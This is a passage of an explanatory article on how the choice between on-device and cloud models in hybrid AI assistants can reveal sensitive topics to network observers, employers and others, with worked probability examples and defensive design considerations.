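# Routing decisions as a privacy side channel in hybrid on-device and cloud assistants

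## How a hybrid assistant chooses between device and cloud, and who can watch

A hybrid assistant answers some requests with a small language model on the user's phone or computer and sends others to a larger model in the cloud, on a company's servers. This keeps many messages on the device and reduces the company's computing costs. But when the choice between device and cloud depends on what the user wrote, anyone who can see the choice learns something about the message, even if it is encrypted.

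Suppose a user tells her phone's assistant that she has been thinking about hurting herself. The small model on the phone flags the message as a mention of self-harm. The developer wants a larger model to handle such messages, so the phone opens an encrypted connection to a cloud server. Someone watching the home network cannot read the traffic but can see the connection open. If the phone answered her earlier questions about recipes and alarms without connecting to anything, the watcher now knows that this message differed from the others. No published study appears to have measured this leak on a commercial phone assistant, and the nearest evidence comes from related systems.

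### From the message to the reply

The message first reaches the local model, which has to be small because a phone has limited memory and battery. Apple's Siri is a current example of a hybrid assistant. In June 2026 Apple announced five models for its devices and services, two that run on the device and three that run in the cloud on its Private Cloud Compute system. The basic on-device model has 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The stronger one has 20 billion but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time. The most capable cloud model, which runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres, handles the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and operating other software. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?* describes the new Siri as a beta that handles as much as it can on the phone and sends queries that are too complex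 to the cloud.

Small models are considerably less capable than large ones. *HybridFlow* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model suited to devices with a large cloud model on four sets of hard reasoning questions. Prompted directly, the small model averaged 14 percent correct and the large one 53 percent. A developer who wants good answers to hard questions therefore needs a way to use a cloud model.

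For each request, the router decides whether to use the device's small model or the larger cloud model. The router can be a separate classifier, a fixed rule in the software, or a judgement by the small model itself. Apple calls its version the "System Orchestrator", and The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence gets a second shot with help from Google and Nvidia* (2026) reports that Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, called it central to the system's privacy architecture. Some routers decide before any model has answered. Others let the small model draft a reply, check the draft, and send the request to the cloud model ("escalate" it) only if the draft looks unreliable. The order affects what an outsider sees, because a router that waits for a draft connects to the cloud later.

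Some routing decisions depend on the feature or the device rather than the user's words. According to Apple's September 2026 privacy notice, an on-device model ranks notifications, while the image generator sends the user's description to a server. The image generator's connection reveals that the user is making a picture, but little about what it shows. The Decoder reports that devices unable to run Apple's strongest on-device model get many features only through the cloud, so on an older phone, a request sent to the cloud may reflect the phone more than the message. The leak is worst when two requests made through the same feature on the same phone can take different paths because of their content.

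When a request goes to the cloud, the large model generates its reply one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. Most assistants stream the reply, sending pieces to the user while the model is still generating the rest. These pieces cross the network as encrypted packets whose sizes and timing partly depend on the text. A reply from the local model also appears on the screen bit by bit, but it is not sent over the network.

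### Difficulty, privacy and safety as reasons to route

Difficulty-based routing sends a request to the larger model when the small one is likely to answer it badly. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, built a widely used router of this kind. They started from about 80,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. From the votes they trained a predictor that estimates, for a new query q, the probability that a strong model would beat a weak one. The routing rule is then a single comparison:

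send q to the strong model if P(strong model wins | q) ≥ α, and otherwise to the weak model.

The operator chooses the threshold α. Raising it keeps more queries on the weak model, which saves money but lowers quality. In one of the paper's examples, sending about 37 percent of queries to GPT-4 and the rest to the weaker Mixtral-8x7B recovered half of the quality gap between the two models. The threshold also determines how common escalations are, and so how much each one stands out. Both models in these experiments ran remotely, but a phone could apply the same rule.

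Dong and colleagues designed their router for systems split between device and cloud. It divides a query into subtasks and scores each by how much accuracy the cloud would add relative to the extra delay and expense. A subtask goes to the cloud if its score passes a threshold, which rises when the system exceeds its budget. One query can therefore produce several escalations, and an observer can learn more from their number and spacing than from a single yes-or-no decision.

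A request's difficulty is not independent of its topic. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, found that routers of this kind also send some sensitive requests to the strong model at a different rate than other requests of similar length. Whether the rate is higher or lower depends on the topic and the router.

Privacy-driven routing keeps sensitive requests on the device. In the design by Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, software on the device searches the message for named entities such as people, places and diagnoses. Each category carries a weight for how sensitive it is, and the weights of the entities found add up to a risk score. The software also checks for first-person pronouns and personal names. "Which country is Tokyo located in?" and "I plan to travel solo to Tokyo for three days" both mention Tokyo, but only the second suggests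 something about the writer's life, so only there does the software mark the city for protection. A small classifier turns these signals into a choice among three paths:

- Low-risk prompts go straight to the cloud.
- High-risk prompts stay on the device.
- For prompts in between, the device replaces sensitive entities at random, the cloud returns a short outline of an answer, and the local model completes it using the original message.

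Zhan and colleagues' router always takes the path with the highest score, so chance never sends a sensitive prompt down a less protected path. This protects the content, but it also means the same message takes the same path every time, so an observer can rely on the path as a clue. The cloud returns a concise outline for medium-risk prompts, so the size of the reply might distinguish them from low-risk ones, though Zhan and colleagues did not study this.

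Privacy systems do not have to route this way. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) uses the local model to rewrite the user's request without the private details, sends the rewritten version to a remote model, and combines the remote answer with the original request. In the best set-up, the final answer kept its quality for 85.5 percent of queries, and 7.5 percent of the private information reached the remote model. As described, the pipeline calls the remote model for every query, so an observer on the network sees a connection whether or not the message was sensitive. The connection itself therefore reveals much less than it does under PRISM.

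Safety-driven routing sends risky requests, such as mentions of self-harm, to a larger model that handles them better. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, when OpenAI announced a safety rule in September 2025. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) said that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had picked. The next month, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) confirmed that OpenAI had re-routed sensitive conversations to safer models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary and happens message by message (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

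This switch takes place between cloud models, so a ChatGPT user's messages leave the device in any case, and the rule does not produce the new connection in the opening example. But the reason for the switch, that models differ considerably in how they respond to people in crisis, also applies to a hybrid assistant. In difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the experts whom OpenAI consulted found 52 percent fewer undesired answers from its updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. A developer whose local model is weaker than either would have a strong reason to escalate such messages to the cloud. If the developer also copied the message-by-message switching, an observer could link the escalation to a particular message within seconds of the user sending it. The trigger would also be rare, since OpenAI estimated that about 0.05 percent of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal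 thoughts or intent.

Privacy-driven and safety-driven rules thus send the same sensitive message in opposite directions. The table shows where four messages would go under idealised versions of the rules, each acting alone, assuming that a safety-driven router keeps unflagged messages on the device.

| Message | Difficulty-based | Privacy-driven | Safety-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of France?" | Device | Cloud | Device |
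| A hard mathematics problem | Cloud | Cloud | Device |
| A question about symptoms after a positive HIV test | Depends on the small model's ability | Device | Device, unless the rule covers medical risk |
| A mention of self-harm | Depends on the small model's ability | Device | Cloud |

Under a safety-driven rule, a connection to the cloud is the sign of a sensitive message. The sign under a privacy-driven rule is the lack of a connection, which is harder to notice. An observer can interpret it only if they know the user made a request, perhaps because they saw her typing.

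Real routers do not fit the table neatly. Going by its published formulas, PRISM's risk score counts only named entities. A message in which a user says she wants to hurt herself, but names no person, place or diagnosis, could therefore score zero, and the router might send it to the cloud as it would an ordinary factual question. An assistant may also combine several rules, and its developer then has to decide which one prevails when they conflict. An observer who sees such an assistant connect to the cloud cannot tell from the connection alone whether the user asked a hard question or is in crisis. This ambiguity gives the user some protection, but less if the reply traffic or the time of night helps the observer tell the two apart.

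### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

With encryption, only the device and the server can read the request and the reply. An observer along the route can still record the packets' destination network address, timing, direction, number and individual sizes. Common encryption methods barely change the length of the data, so longer text still takes more bytes to send.

Such facts are metadata, which describe a message without including its content. Examples are its time, size and destination, and the model that served it. A side channel is an observable by-product of a system's operation, such as timing or traffic volume, that reveals what its designers meant to keep secret. Metadata become a side channel when they reveal the content of a message. A hybrid assistant has two side channels, the decision to escalate and the shape of the streamed reply. A chatbot that runs entirely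 in the cloud has only the second, because every message leaves the device and the connection itself reveals only that someone is chatting.

Encryption in transit protects data from eavesdropping and tampering on the network, but not from the server that decrypts it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* about their own system, in which a device and a server share the work of one model. The server still sees whatever it has to decrypt to do its part.

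### The observers and the harm each could do

Any observer needs some idea of how the assistant routes messages. They can easily get this by installing the same assistant on their own phone, sending it messages on different subjects and noting which ones make it connect to the cloud.

**Someone on the same Wi-Fi** could be a partner, a flatmate or a stranger in a café. A person who controls the Wi-Fi access point can see which addresses the phone contacts, when, and how much data moves. A person who is only within radio range of a password-protected network usually sees less, mainly that the phone is active and the timing of its traffic. Both are network observers, meaning that they can see encrypted packets but cannot read or alter them. Because they are nearby, they may see the user pick up the phone, which lets them match a burst of traffic to a person and a moment. They are also the most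 likely to notice that a request produced no traffic. A controlling partner who concludes that the user has confided in the assistant about self-harm or violence at home could confront her, take the phone away or hurt her.

An internet provider carries the traffic of many households for years and knows the name on each account. A state can order the provider to hand over records or can tap the lines itself. Neither can see into the room, so where a family shares a connection they may not know who was typing. But they can search months of traffic for accounts whose phones send requests to the cloud in an unusual pattern, and draw up a list. In a country that prosecutes abortion or dissent, the police could visit people on that list, even though the evidence would be weak and many of them would be there by mistake. A commercial provider could sell the same guesses to advertisers where the law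 allows it.

Researchers have described this kind of observer but have not tested one against a working hybrid assistant. *AVEC* (Gaikwad, 2025) proposes a design in which a device handles some queries and delegates others. It assumes that outsiders can monitor traffic patterns despite encryption, and treats the decision to delegate as itself a leak. Gaikwad evaluated the design only in simulation.

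**An employer may run a gateway**, a server that passes employees' requests to outside models. Its records can identify the employee, the model that answered, the time and the number of tokens. Chen documents that many gateways can keep such records even when the company has turned off content logging. The employer therefore doesn't have to infer anything from packets. If the router is in the gateway, the records contain every routing decision. If the router is on the employee's device, the gateway receives only the escalated requests, and the employer learns about the others only if the device reports them. Chen treats an insider with ordinary administrative access as the main adversary and notes that security teams, finance departments and the gateway's vendor may see parts of the same records. A manager who suspects from these records that an employee has a health problem could pass her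 over for promotion or find a pretext to dismiss her.

**The cloud provider.** The company that runs the large model normally has to decrypt a request to answer it, so it can read escalated messages and learns little more from the routing decision. But if a safety rule sent the message, the provider may also hold a record that the device judged the user to be at risk, which is easier to search, leak or subpoena than a large set of conversations. Some providers design their systems to limit what they can see. Apple says its Private Cloud Compute servers neither keep requests nor make them accessible to the company. Apple may still collect the approximate size of a request and its response, the feature involved and the time taken, but says it cannot link this data to the user's account. When a privacy-driven rule keeps a message on the phone, the provider receives nothing and usually cannot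 tell whether the user asked anything.

**Another app or another person on the device.** An app that cannot read the assistant's messages might still detect that the phone is sending data or that the processor is busy with the local model. How much it can learn depends on what the operating system lets apps see about each other. Gaikwad leaves this observer out of AVEC, which assumes a trustworthy device. A malicious app could send its inferences to a data broker or to whoever installed it, such as a stalker who had the phone for a few minutes.

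Someone holding the unlocked phone may not need any technical skill to see which requests went to the cloud. Apple lets users turn on and export, from the settings menu, a report of the requests the phone sent to Apple's cloud servers, so that they can check what leaves their device. A parent or partner who opens the report sees these requests separated from everything the phone handled itself. If an assistant's routing rule sends sensitive messages to the cloud for safety reasons, a report like this would include them.

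## How much a routing decision reveals

An observer who sees only whether a request went to the cloud learns a single bit. How much that bit reveals depends on how often sensitive requests go to the cloud, how often other requests do, and how common sensitive requests are. The percentages in the worked example below show how the calculation works and are not estimates for any product.

### Escalation rates and Bayes' rule

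Let p be the share of sensitive requests that the router escalates to the cloud, and q the share of other requests that it escalates. "Sensitive" means whatever the observer wants to find out. A controlling partner may care about self-harm and a police force about abortion, and the same router can have a different p for each. If p equals q, the routing decision reveals nothing about whether a request is sensitive, because sensitive requests leave the device as often as the rest.

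The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the request is sensitive, divided by its probability if the request is not. If sensitive requests are escalated with probability p and other requests with probability q, the ratio is p/q for an escalation and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for a request that stays on the device. A ratio above 1 makes it more likely that the request is sensitive, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of 1 carries no information.

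Bayes' rule combines this ratio with what the observer believed beforehand:

updated odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 2 percent probability means odds of 2 to 98.

The two rates describe a mixture of messages, and the router itself need not be random. A p of 90 percent can mean that nine in ten of the sensitive messages people write always trigger the rule and the rest never do. If an observer has narrowed the possibilities to two messages, one that always escalates and one that never does, a single routing decision reveals which was sent. Gaikwad proves that such a fixed rule therefore cannot satisfy differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one input changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor.

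### When sensitive requests go to the cloud

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 20 (2 percent) are sensitive. A safety-driven rule escalates 90 percent of the sensitive requests and 20 percent of the ordinary ones, some because they are hard and some because the classifier wrongly flags them. The observer sees 214 connections to the cloud, 18 from sensitive requests and 196 from ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and the probability that an escalated request is sensitive is 18/214, or about 8 percent. That is about four times the original 2 percent, but more than nine in ten escalations still come from ordinary requests.

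Suppose the local model improves until only 2 percent of ordinary requests need the cloud. The developer has not changed how sensitive requests are handled, so the same 18 escalate, alongside about 20 others. The likelihood ratio rises to 45, and the probability that an escalated request is sensitive rises to about 48 percent. A better local model keeps more messages on the phone, which is good for privacy, but it also makes each remaining escalation more revealing.

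The observer's starting belief matters as much as the likelihood ratio. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 percent of ChatGPT messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If sensitive requests are that rare, even the ratio of 45 would raise the probability to only about 2 percent, so an internet provider searching all its customers for such messages would mostly find false alarms. But if a man who already suspects something thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the message he has just watched his partner type is about self-harm, the weaker ratio of 4.5 raises that to 66 percent.

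The same problem arises in website fingerprinting, where an observer tries to identify the web page someone is visiting from their encrypted traffic. *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (2018) argues that a high detection rate does little to show how well such an attack works, because almost every page accounts for a tiny share of all visits. It recommends judging attacks by their precision, the share of positive identifications that are correct. The 8 and 48 percent above are precisions. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) tested attacks on Tor, a network that hides which sites its users visit, and found that precision collapsed as the proportion of unrelated traffic grew.

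A fingerprinting attacker can respond by requiring stronger evidence before naming a page, but will then miss more real visits. Someone who sees one routing decision cannot make this adjustment, because the decision is only a yes or a no and the router's developer has in effect already set both error rates.

### When sensitive requests stay on the device

Under a privacy-driven rule, a request that produces no cloud traffic is more likely to be sensitive. Suppose the rule mistakenly sends 5 percent of sensitive requests to the cloud, along with 50 percent of ordinary ones. Of the 1,000 requests, 19 sensitive and 490 ordinary ones stay on the device. Seeing no traffic therefore raises the probability that a request is sensitive from 2 percent to 19/509, or about 3.7 percent, while seeing an escalation lowers it to about 0.2 percent.

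The leak is small because half of the ordinary requests stay on the device too. Even if the rule caught every sensitive request, silence would at most double the odds that a request was sensitive. But this protection depends on the capable local model in the example. With a local model so weak that 98 percent of ordinary requests went to the cloud, silence would raise the probability to about 49 percent, much like an escalation under the safety-driven rule when ordinary escalations are few. In both cases, sensitive requests take a path that ordinary requests rarely use.

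All this holds only for an observer who knows that the user made a request. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of asking her assistant one question in a given hour, and otherwise asks none. If 2 percent of questions are sensitive, the chance that she asks a sensitive one in that hour is 0.2 percent. After an hour without traffic, an observer who cannot see her should still put the chance at 0.2 percent, because by far the most likely explanation is that she asked nothing.

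Someone in the same room may see or hear the user talking to the assistant, but a remote observer has less evidence. If several messages in a conversation reach the cloud at short intervals and the next arrives after a longer gap, the observer might guess that the local model handled a message in between, but the user may equally have put the phone down for a minute. No published study appears to have tested how reliable such guesses are.

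An administrator with a complete routing log sees every routing decision, so a privacy-driven rule can leak as much to them as a safety-driven one, and which leaks more depends only on p and q. The safety-driven rule leaks considerably more to a network observer outside the room, because the escalation itself is evidence that the user made a request.

### A single score for the rule

Researchers often summarise how well an attack works with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the attacker's score ranks a randomly chosen sensitive request above a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

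For a single routing decision the AUC follows directly from p and q. Suppose sensitive requests escalate more often, so the observer gives an escalation the score 1 and silence the score 0. Pick one sensitive and one ordinary request at random:

- The sensitive request scores higher if it escalates and the ordinary one does not, which has probability p(1 − q).
- The two tie if both escalate or neither does, which has probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

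Adding the first probability to half of the second gives

AUC = p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q)

If sensitive requests escalate less often, the observer scores silence as 1 instead, and p and q change places. Both cases fit into one formula:

AUC = ½ + ½|p − q|

Using the absolute value assumes that the observer knows which way the rule is biased. Chen derives the same result and checks it against real chat logs. For requests that a language model had labelled medical, the predicted score was 0.654 and a fitted attacker scored 0.651.

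The table applies the formula to the worked example. In every row, 2 percent of requests are sensitive.

| Illustrative rule | p | q | Chance of a sensitive request after an escalation | Chance after silence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-driven, ordinary requests often escalate | 90% | 20% | 8.4% | 0.25% | 0.85 |
| Safety-driven, ordinary requests rarely escalate | 90% | 2% | 48% | 0.21% | 0.94 |
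| Privacy-driven | 5% | 50% | 0.2% | 3.7% | 0.725 |

Between the first two rows, the AUC rises only from 0.85 to 0.94, while the chance that an escalated request is sensitive rises almost sixfold. The AUC depends only on the difference between p and q, whereas the observer's updated belief depends on their ratio and on how common sensitive requests are.

A low AUC can therefore hide a serious leak. A rule that escalates 10 percent of sensitive requests and 0.1 percent of the others has an AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance. But among 1,000 requests, 20 of them sensitive, it would escalate two sensitive requests and about one other, so an observer who sees an escalation can be about 67 percent sure that the request is sensitive. The rule would miss most sensitive requests, which gives some protection to a person who makes only one. *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*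 points out that repeated visits remove this protection, because an attacker who rarely detects a visit, but is usually right when he does, gets another chance each time. If each sensitive request independently had a 10 percent chance of escalating under this rule, a user who made 20 of them would have an 88 percent chance of at least one escalation.

### Many requests from one user

An observer who watches the same person for weeks can combine many weak clues. Return to the safety-driven rule that escalates 90 percent of sensitive requests and 20 percent of others, and compare two users. One in five of the first user's requests is sensitive, and none of the second user's are. The first user's requests escalate at a rate of

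0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

and the second user's at a rate of 0.20. If an observer knows that someone made T requests, of which k escalated, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first kind of user is

(0.34/0.20)^k × (0.66/0.80)^(T − k)

Each escalation multiplies the ratio by 1.7, and each request that isn't escalated multiplies it by 0.825. The first user would average about seven escalations in 20 requests, and seven give a ratio of about 3.4. If one user in 50 asks sensitive questions this often, seven escalations raise the observer's estimate that a user is one of them from 2 percent to about 6 percent. An observer who flagged everyone with seven or more escalations would catch about 55 percent of these frequent askers and wrongly flag about 9 percent of users with no sensitive requests.

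Twenty requests are fairly weak evidence under this rule, but the ratio grows exponentially with the number of requests if the proportion of escalations stays the same. With 35 escalations in 100 requests, it reaches about 430, and the observer's belief rises to about 90 percent.

An observer needs far fewer requests to tell the two users apart when ordinary requests rarely escalate. If only 2 percent of ordinary requests escalate, the frequent asker escalates 19.6 percent of the time and the other user 2 percent. Four escalations in 20 requests, about the frequent asker's average, then give a likelihood ratio of about 390, nearly as much evidence as the previous rule gave after 100 requests. Under the privacy-driven rule, the frequent asker escalates 41 percent of the time and the other user 50 percent. Eight escalations in 20 requests, also about the frequent asker's average, give a ratio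 of only 1.5.

All of these figures depend on the observer knowing the total number of requests. An administrator with a full log knows it, but a network observer may see only the escalations. Seven escalations could come from 20 requests that often touched a sensitive subject, or from 35 that never did. The missing total matters less when ordinary escalations are rare. At a rate of 2 percent, a user with no sensitive requests would need about 200 requests to produce four escalations, and an observer who knew even roughly how much she uses her phone could rule that out.

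The multiplication also assumes that requests are independent, meaning that for a given kind of user, each request escalates with the same probability whatever happened to the others. People's requests aren't independent. Someone worried about a lump may ask six questions about it in ten minutes, and if all six escalate, the observer has learned about one worry and should not count it six times. Some assistants may also keep a whole conversation on the model that answered its first message, in which case every later decision repeats the first.

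Users' escalation rates also differ for reasons unrelated to sensitive subjects. If the routing rule also considers difficulty, a student who asks for help with hard mathematics may have half of her requests escalated. An attacker who watches her for longer can estimate her escalation rate more precisely, but still can't tell why it is high. Chen shows that an attack based on the number of escalations can therefore stop improving before it reaches certainty, however many requests the attacker sees. In Chen's chat logs, a model in which only the topic affected routing predicted an AUC of 0.83 for identifying users who often ask medical questions from 20 decisions, while the actual attack reached 0.71. The ratios of 390 and 430 above similarly overstate how much an observer can learn.

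*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (Liu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) goes further and claims that the information an observer gains grows in direct proportion to the number of sessions. This growth cannot continue indefinitely, because whether someone is a frequent asker is a yes-or-no question, and an observer can learn no more than its answer. The paper's main theorem, that efficient encrypted systems must leak, does not settle this case because its conditions exclude an observer who records only whether there is traffic. In a hybrid assistant, that record alone leaks information whenever p and q differ.

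### The design choices that matter most

Under a safety-driven rule, how much an escalation reveals depends most on q, the escalation rate of ordinary requests. Raising p from 90 to 100 percent increases the likelihood ratio of an escalation by only a ninth, while cutting q from 20 to 2 percent multiplies it by ten. Lowering p would reduce the leak but would leave more people in crisis with the weaker model, which defeats the purpose of the rule. A developer who wants to know how exposed users are should therefore first measure how often ordinary requests reach the cloud or, under a privacy-driven rule, how often they stay on the device.

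An average across all users can understate how much an escalation reveals about one of them. If ordinary escalations come mostly from people who write code during the day, they do little to hide someone who usually asks about recipes and alarms and then sends one message about self-harm at three in the morning. The observer can compare her escalation with her own usual requests, for which q may be close to zero.

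A routing decision also reveals more when risky requests have their own route. Suppose hard questions go to a general cloud model, while messages flagged for self-harm go to a separate model. The flag catches 90 percent of sensitive requests and wrongly catches 0.5 percent of the others. Among 1,000 requests, the separate model receives 18 of the 20 sensitive ones and about five ordinary ones, so each request it receives has a 79 percent chance of being sensitive. The general model may still receive nearly 200 ordinary requests, but these don't obscure the flagged ones from an observer who can tell the two destinations apart. An administrator can do so by reading the model's name in the log. A network observer would need a visible difference, such as a separate server address.

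Chen notes that when a route depends on sensitivity, the routing record contains the sensitivity label itself. One router in Chen's study sorts requests by subject, and its health label made it much easier to identify frequent medical askers than did the decisions of routers that weigh quality against cost. A developer can avoid creating such a label by sending hard questions and risky messages to the same model at the same address. In the example, that would bring the observer's 79 percent back down to about 8 percent, provided the model handles a person in crisis as well as the specialised one would.

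## How an observer detects that a request left the device

The calculations so far assume that the observer knows whether a request went to the cloud. Without a routing log, a network observer has to infer it from encrypted traffic, and someone close to the phone has to infer it from delays, data counters or the phone's own records.

### Traffic just after the user speaks or types

When a request goes to the cloud, the phone sends a small burst of packets soon after the user finishes, and a longer stream comes back. The Wi-Fi owner and the internet provider can both see this, but usually only someone in the room can match it to a request.

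Phones also send a lot of traffic unrelated to the assistant, such as mail, photo backups and app updates, and any of it may start just as the local model answers a question. Some AI traffic also begins without a request. Pixel phones send some work to a Google cloud service, and Google's *Private AI Compute* lists Magic Cue, which offers the user timely suggestions, as one of the service's uses. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), who audited the service for Google, note in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the timing of its traffic can show when an email or call arrived and the system summarised it. This traffic leaks a little information, but it also makes the user's own requests harder to pick out.

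How much this noise protects the user depends on the kind of mistake it causes. Suppose the observer notices a real escalation with probability d, and wrongly thinks he has seen one with probability f when the request stayed on the device. If neither probability depends on what the user wrote, sensitive requests look like escalations at the rate pd + (1 − p)f and ordinary requests at the rate qd + (1 − q)f. The gap between the two rates is (p − q)(d − f), so if d is at least f,

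AUC = ½ + ½|p − q|(d − f)

Under the earlier safety-driven rule, with p at 90 percent and q at 2 percent, an escalation made the observer 48 percent sure that a request was sensitive. With d at 95 percent and f at 5 percent, an apparent escalation makes him about 21 percent sure, because false alarms outnumber the real escalations of ordinary requests. Missed escalations protect the user much less than false alarms do. An observer who missed half of all escalations but never raised a false alarm could still be 48 percent sure each time he detected an escalation.

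### Destination address and host name

An observer can avoid many false alarms by ignoring traffic that doesn't go to the assistant's servers. A phone usually reveals its destination in three ways. First, it looks up the server's host name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numerical network addresses. Then it sends the name again while setting up the encrypted connection, because one address may serve many sites. After that, every packet carries the server's address. The Wi-Fi owner and the internet provider can read the name in the lookup and the set-up message unless the phone encrypts them.

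Apple publishes the host names its products use so that companies and schools can allow the traffic through their firewalls. The list includes three hosts for Private Cloud Compute, two under Cloudflare's domain and one under Fastly's. Siri and dictation requests use a different host, as do Apple Intelligence Extensions. An employer, or a partner who controls the home router, can therefore log a phone's connections to Private Cloud Compute by host name, without analyzing packet patterns.

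The separate Siri host might also help an observer identify requests that stayed on the phone. If the phone contacts that host even when the local model answers, the observer would know that the user had asked something and could notice that no connection to Private Cloud Compute followed. Apple's list doesn't specify whether the new Siri works this way.

Encrypting the server's name removes the easiest way to detect a request to the cloud. Encrypted DNS hides the lookup from the local network, though not from the company that answers it. Encrypted Client Hello, an extension of the protocol that secures most web connections, hides the name during connection set-up. The server's IP address stays visible because routers use it to deliver the packets. Companies such as Cloudflare often serve many websites from one address, so the address reveals little about which site the device contacted.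 But if an address serves only the assistant, it is as informative as the name. An observer can learn the likely addresses by testing the assistant on their own phone.

Apple's paid iCloud Private Relay service is a partial remedy. It sends a user's traffic through two proxies so that no single company can link the user's address to their browsing. According to Apple, it mainly protects browsing in Safari but also covers all DNS lookups. That would hide the lookup for an assistant's server from the home network, but not the connection that follows. A network can also block the service. Cisco tells administrators to do this by blocking the lookup of two host names, after which the user sees a notice that Private Relay is off for that network.

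Reused connections make the record less exact. If the phone keeps a connection open between requests, the host name appears only at the start. An internet provider that stores a summary of each connection may then have one long entry for five requests, although someone recording every packet would still see five bursts of traffic.

### The size of the upload

A network observer can also see roughly how much the phone sent. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) found that the median encrypted request was 1,388 bytes for summarisation, where the user supplies the text, and about 78 bytes for mathematics. Using only the request traffic, a classifier identified which of six categories a request belonged to 52 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. Each category had only ten prompts, though, so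 the result partly reflects the lengths of those particular prompts.

For a hybrid assistant, a large upload suggests that the user sent a document or a photograph, while a small one could be almost any short question. Anderson and colleagues found that Google's service added no padding (filler that makes messages of different lengths look alike), so an observer could work out the length of both the request and the reply. They judged this generally not exploitable by itself, but recommended padding for apps that handle especially sensitive requests.

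The assistant may make the upload's size less informative by attaching other material, such as the contents of the screen or the user's recent emails. Attaching the earlier conversation could instead reveal more. If the phone sends the cloud model everything said so far, the upload grows by the length of any exchanges that the local model has handled since the last cloud request. A network observer could then learn that those exchanges took place, although they produced no traffic at the time. A privacy-driven router that withheld them from the cloud would avoid this.

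### The delay before the answer

Someone in the room can notice without equipment that the assistant took longer than usual. A network observer can time the gap between the end of the upload and the start of the reply. The next section covers neural networks split between a device and a server. In experiments on these networks, the same kind of delay shows where the computation stopped.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) measured some of these delays in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* by sending exam questions from a lab device to Apple's cloud model. When the model returned no answer, the median round trip took 2.9 seconds and the longest took 46 seconds. When the model got stuck repeating its reasoning, the median was 22 seconds. Questions on engineering, physics and chemistry tended to produce these loops, so the length of a delay can depend on the subject as well as the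 route. These times are all for failed answers, however, and include network delay.

A slow reply is weak evidence of escalation to the cloud, because the local model may also be slow, especially when it writes a long answer on an old phone. A poor signal can also delay anything that goes over the network.

The delay before the phone connects may be more revealing, because it can distinguish risky questions from hard ones. An assistant might check each message for signs of self-harm before any model answers, but send a hard question to the cloud only after the local model has drafted a poor reply. The flagged message would leave the phone almost at once, and the hard question would leave a few seconds later. An observer who knew when the user pressed send could use this difference to guess why the request left, even if both kinds of request went to the same server. A developer could prevent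 this by sending every escalated request after the same delay, but someone in crisis would then get help more slowly.

### Data counters and records on the phone

Other apps may be able to detect an escalation from how much data the phone has used. *Nothing But Net* (Andreev, Klausner and colleagues, 2018) showed that any Android app could read running totals of the data a phone sent and received, without asking for permission. On older versions of Android, it could also read separate totals for each app, but Google had begun to require a permission for those.

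Predictions of which website a user had visited, based on whole-phone data totals, were correct more than 90 percent of the time with two candidate websites, 75 percent with 35 distinctive ones, and 16 percent with 128 popular ones. Random guessing among the 128 would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. These results describe Android as it was in 2018, and the researchers did not test an assistant. An app trying to detect escalations would look for a small jump in the total just after the user made a request. It would have to learn the time of the request separately, and a text question uses so little data that a background update could easily hide it.

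The phone's own records are easier to use. Apple lets users export a report of cloud requests, which on a Mac covers either the last 15 minutes or the last seven days, according to its instructions. Apple says the report also includes requests sent to ChatGPT if the user has enabled that extension. Google told Anderson and colleagues that Pixel phones list requests to Private AI Compute in the network logs in their settings. heise online's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* found that Apple's report often stayed empty. If cloud requests remain that rare for some users, a single entry will stand out to anyone who opens the file.

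Users have less control over where a request runs. In June 2026 an Apple product manager confirmed that organisations cannot restrict Apple Intelligence to features that run on the device, although they can turn off individual features that may use the cloud. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's software chooses between device and cloud without telling the user. A partner who checks the report may therefore know which requests left the phone when the person who made them does not.

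### Identifying the model from encrypted traffic

Once a request has left the device, the traffic can also reveal which model answered it. So if risky messages go to their own cloud model, giving that model the same network address as the general one may not be enough to hide its use.

Pouryousef and colleagues tested how reliably an observer can tell models apart. They wrote 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories: summarisation, code generation, mathematics, logic, technical explanation and adversarial requests. They sent every prompt 100 times to each of ten open models, which gave 60,000 interactions. Most of the models had between 3 and 15 billion parameters, and all ran on the researchers' own server.

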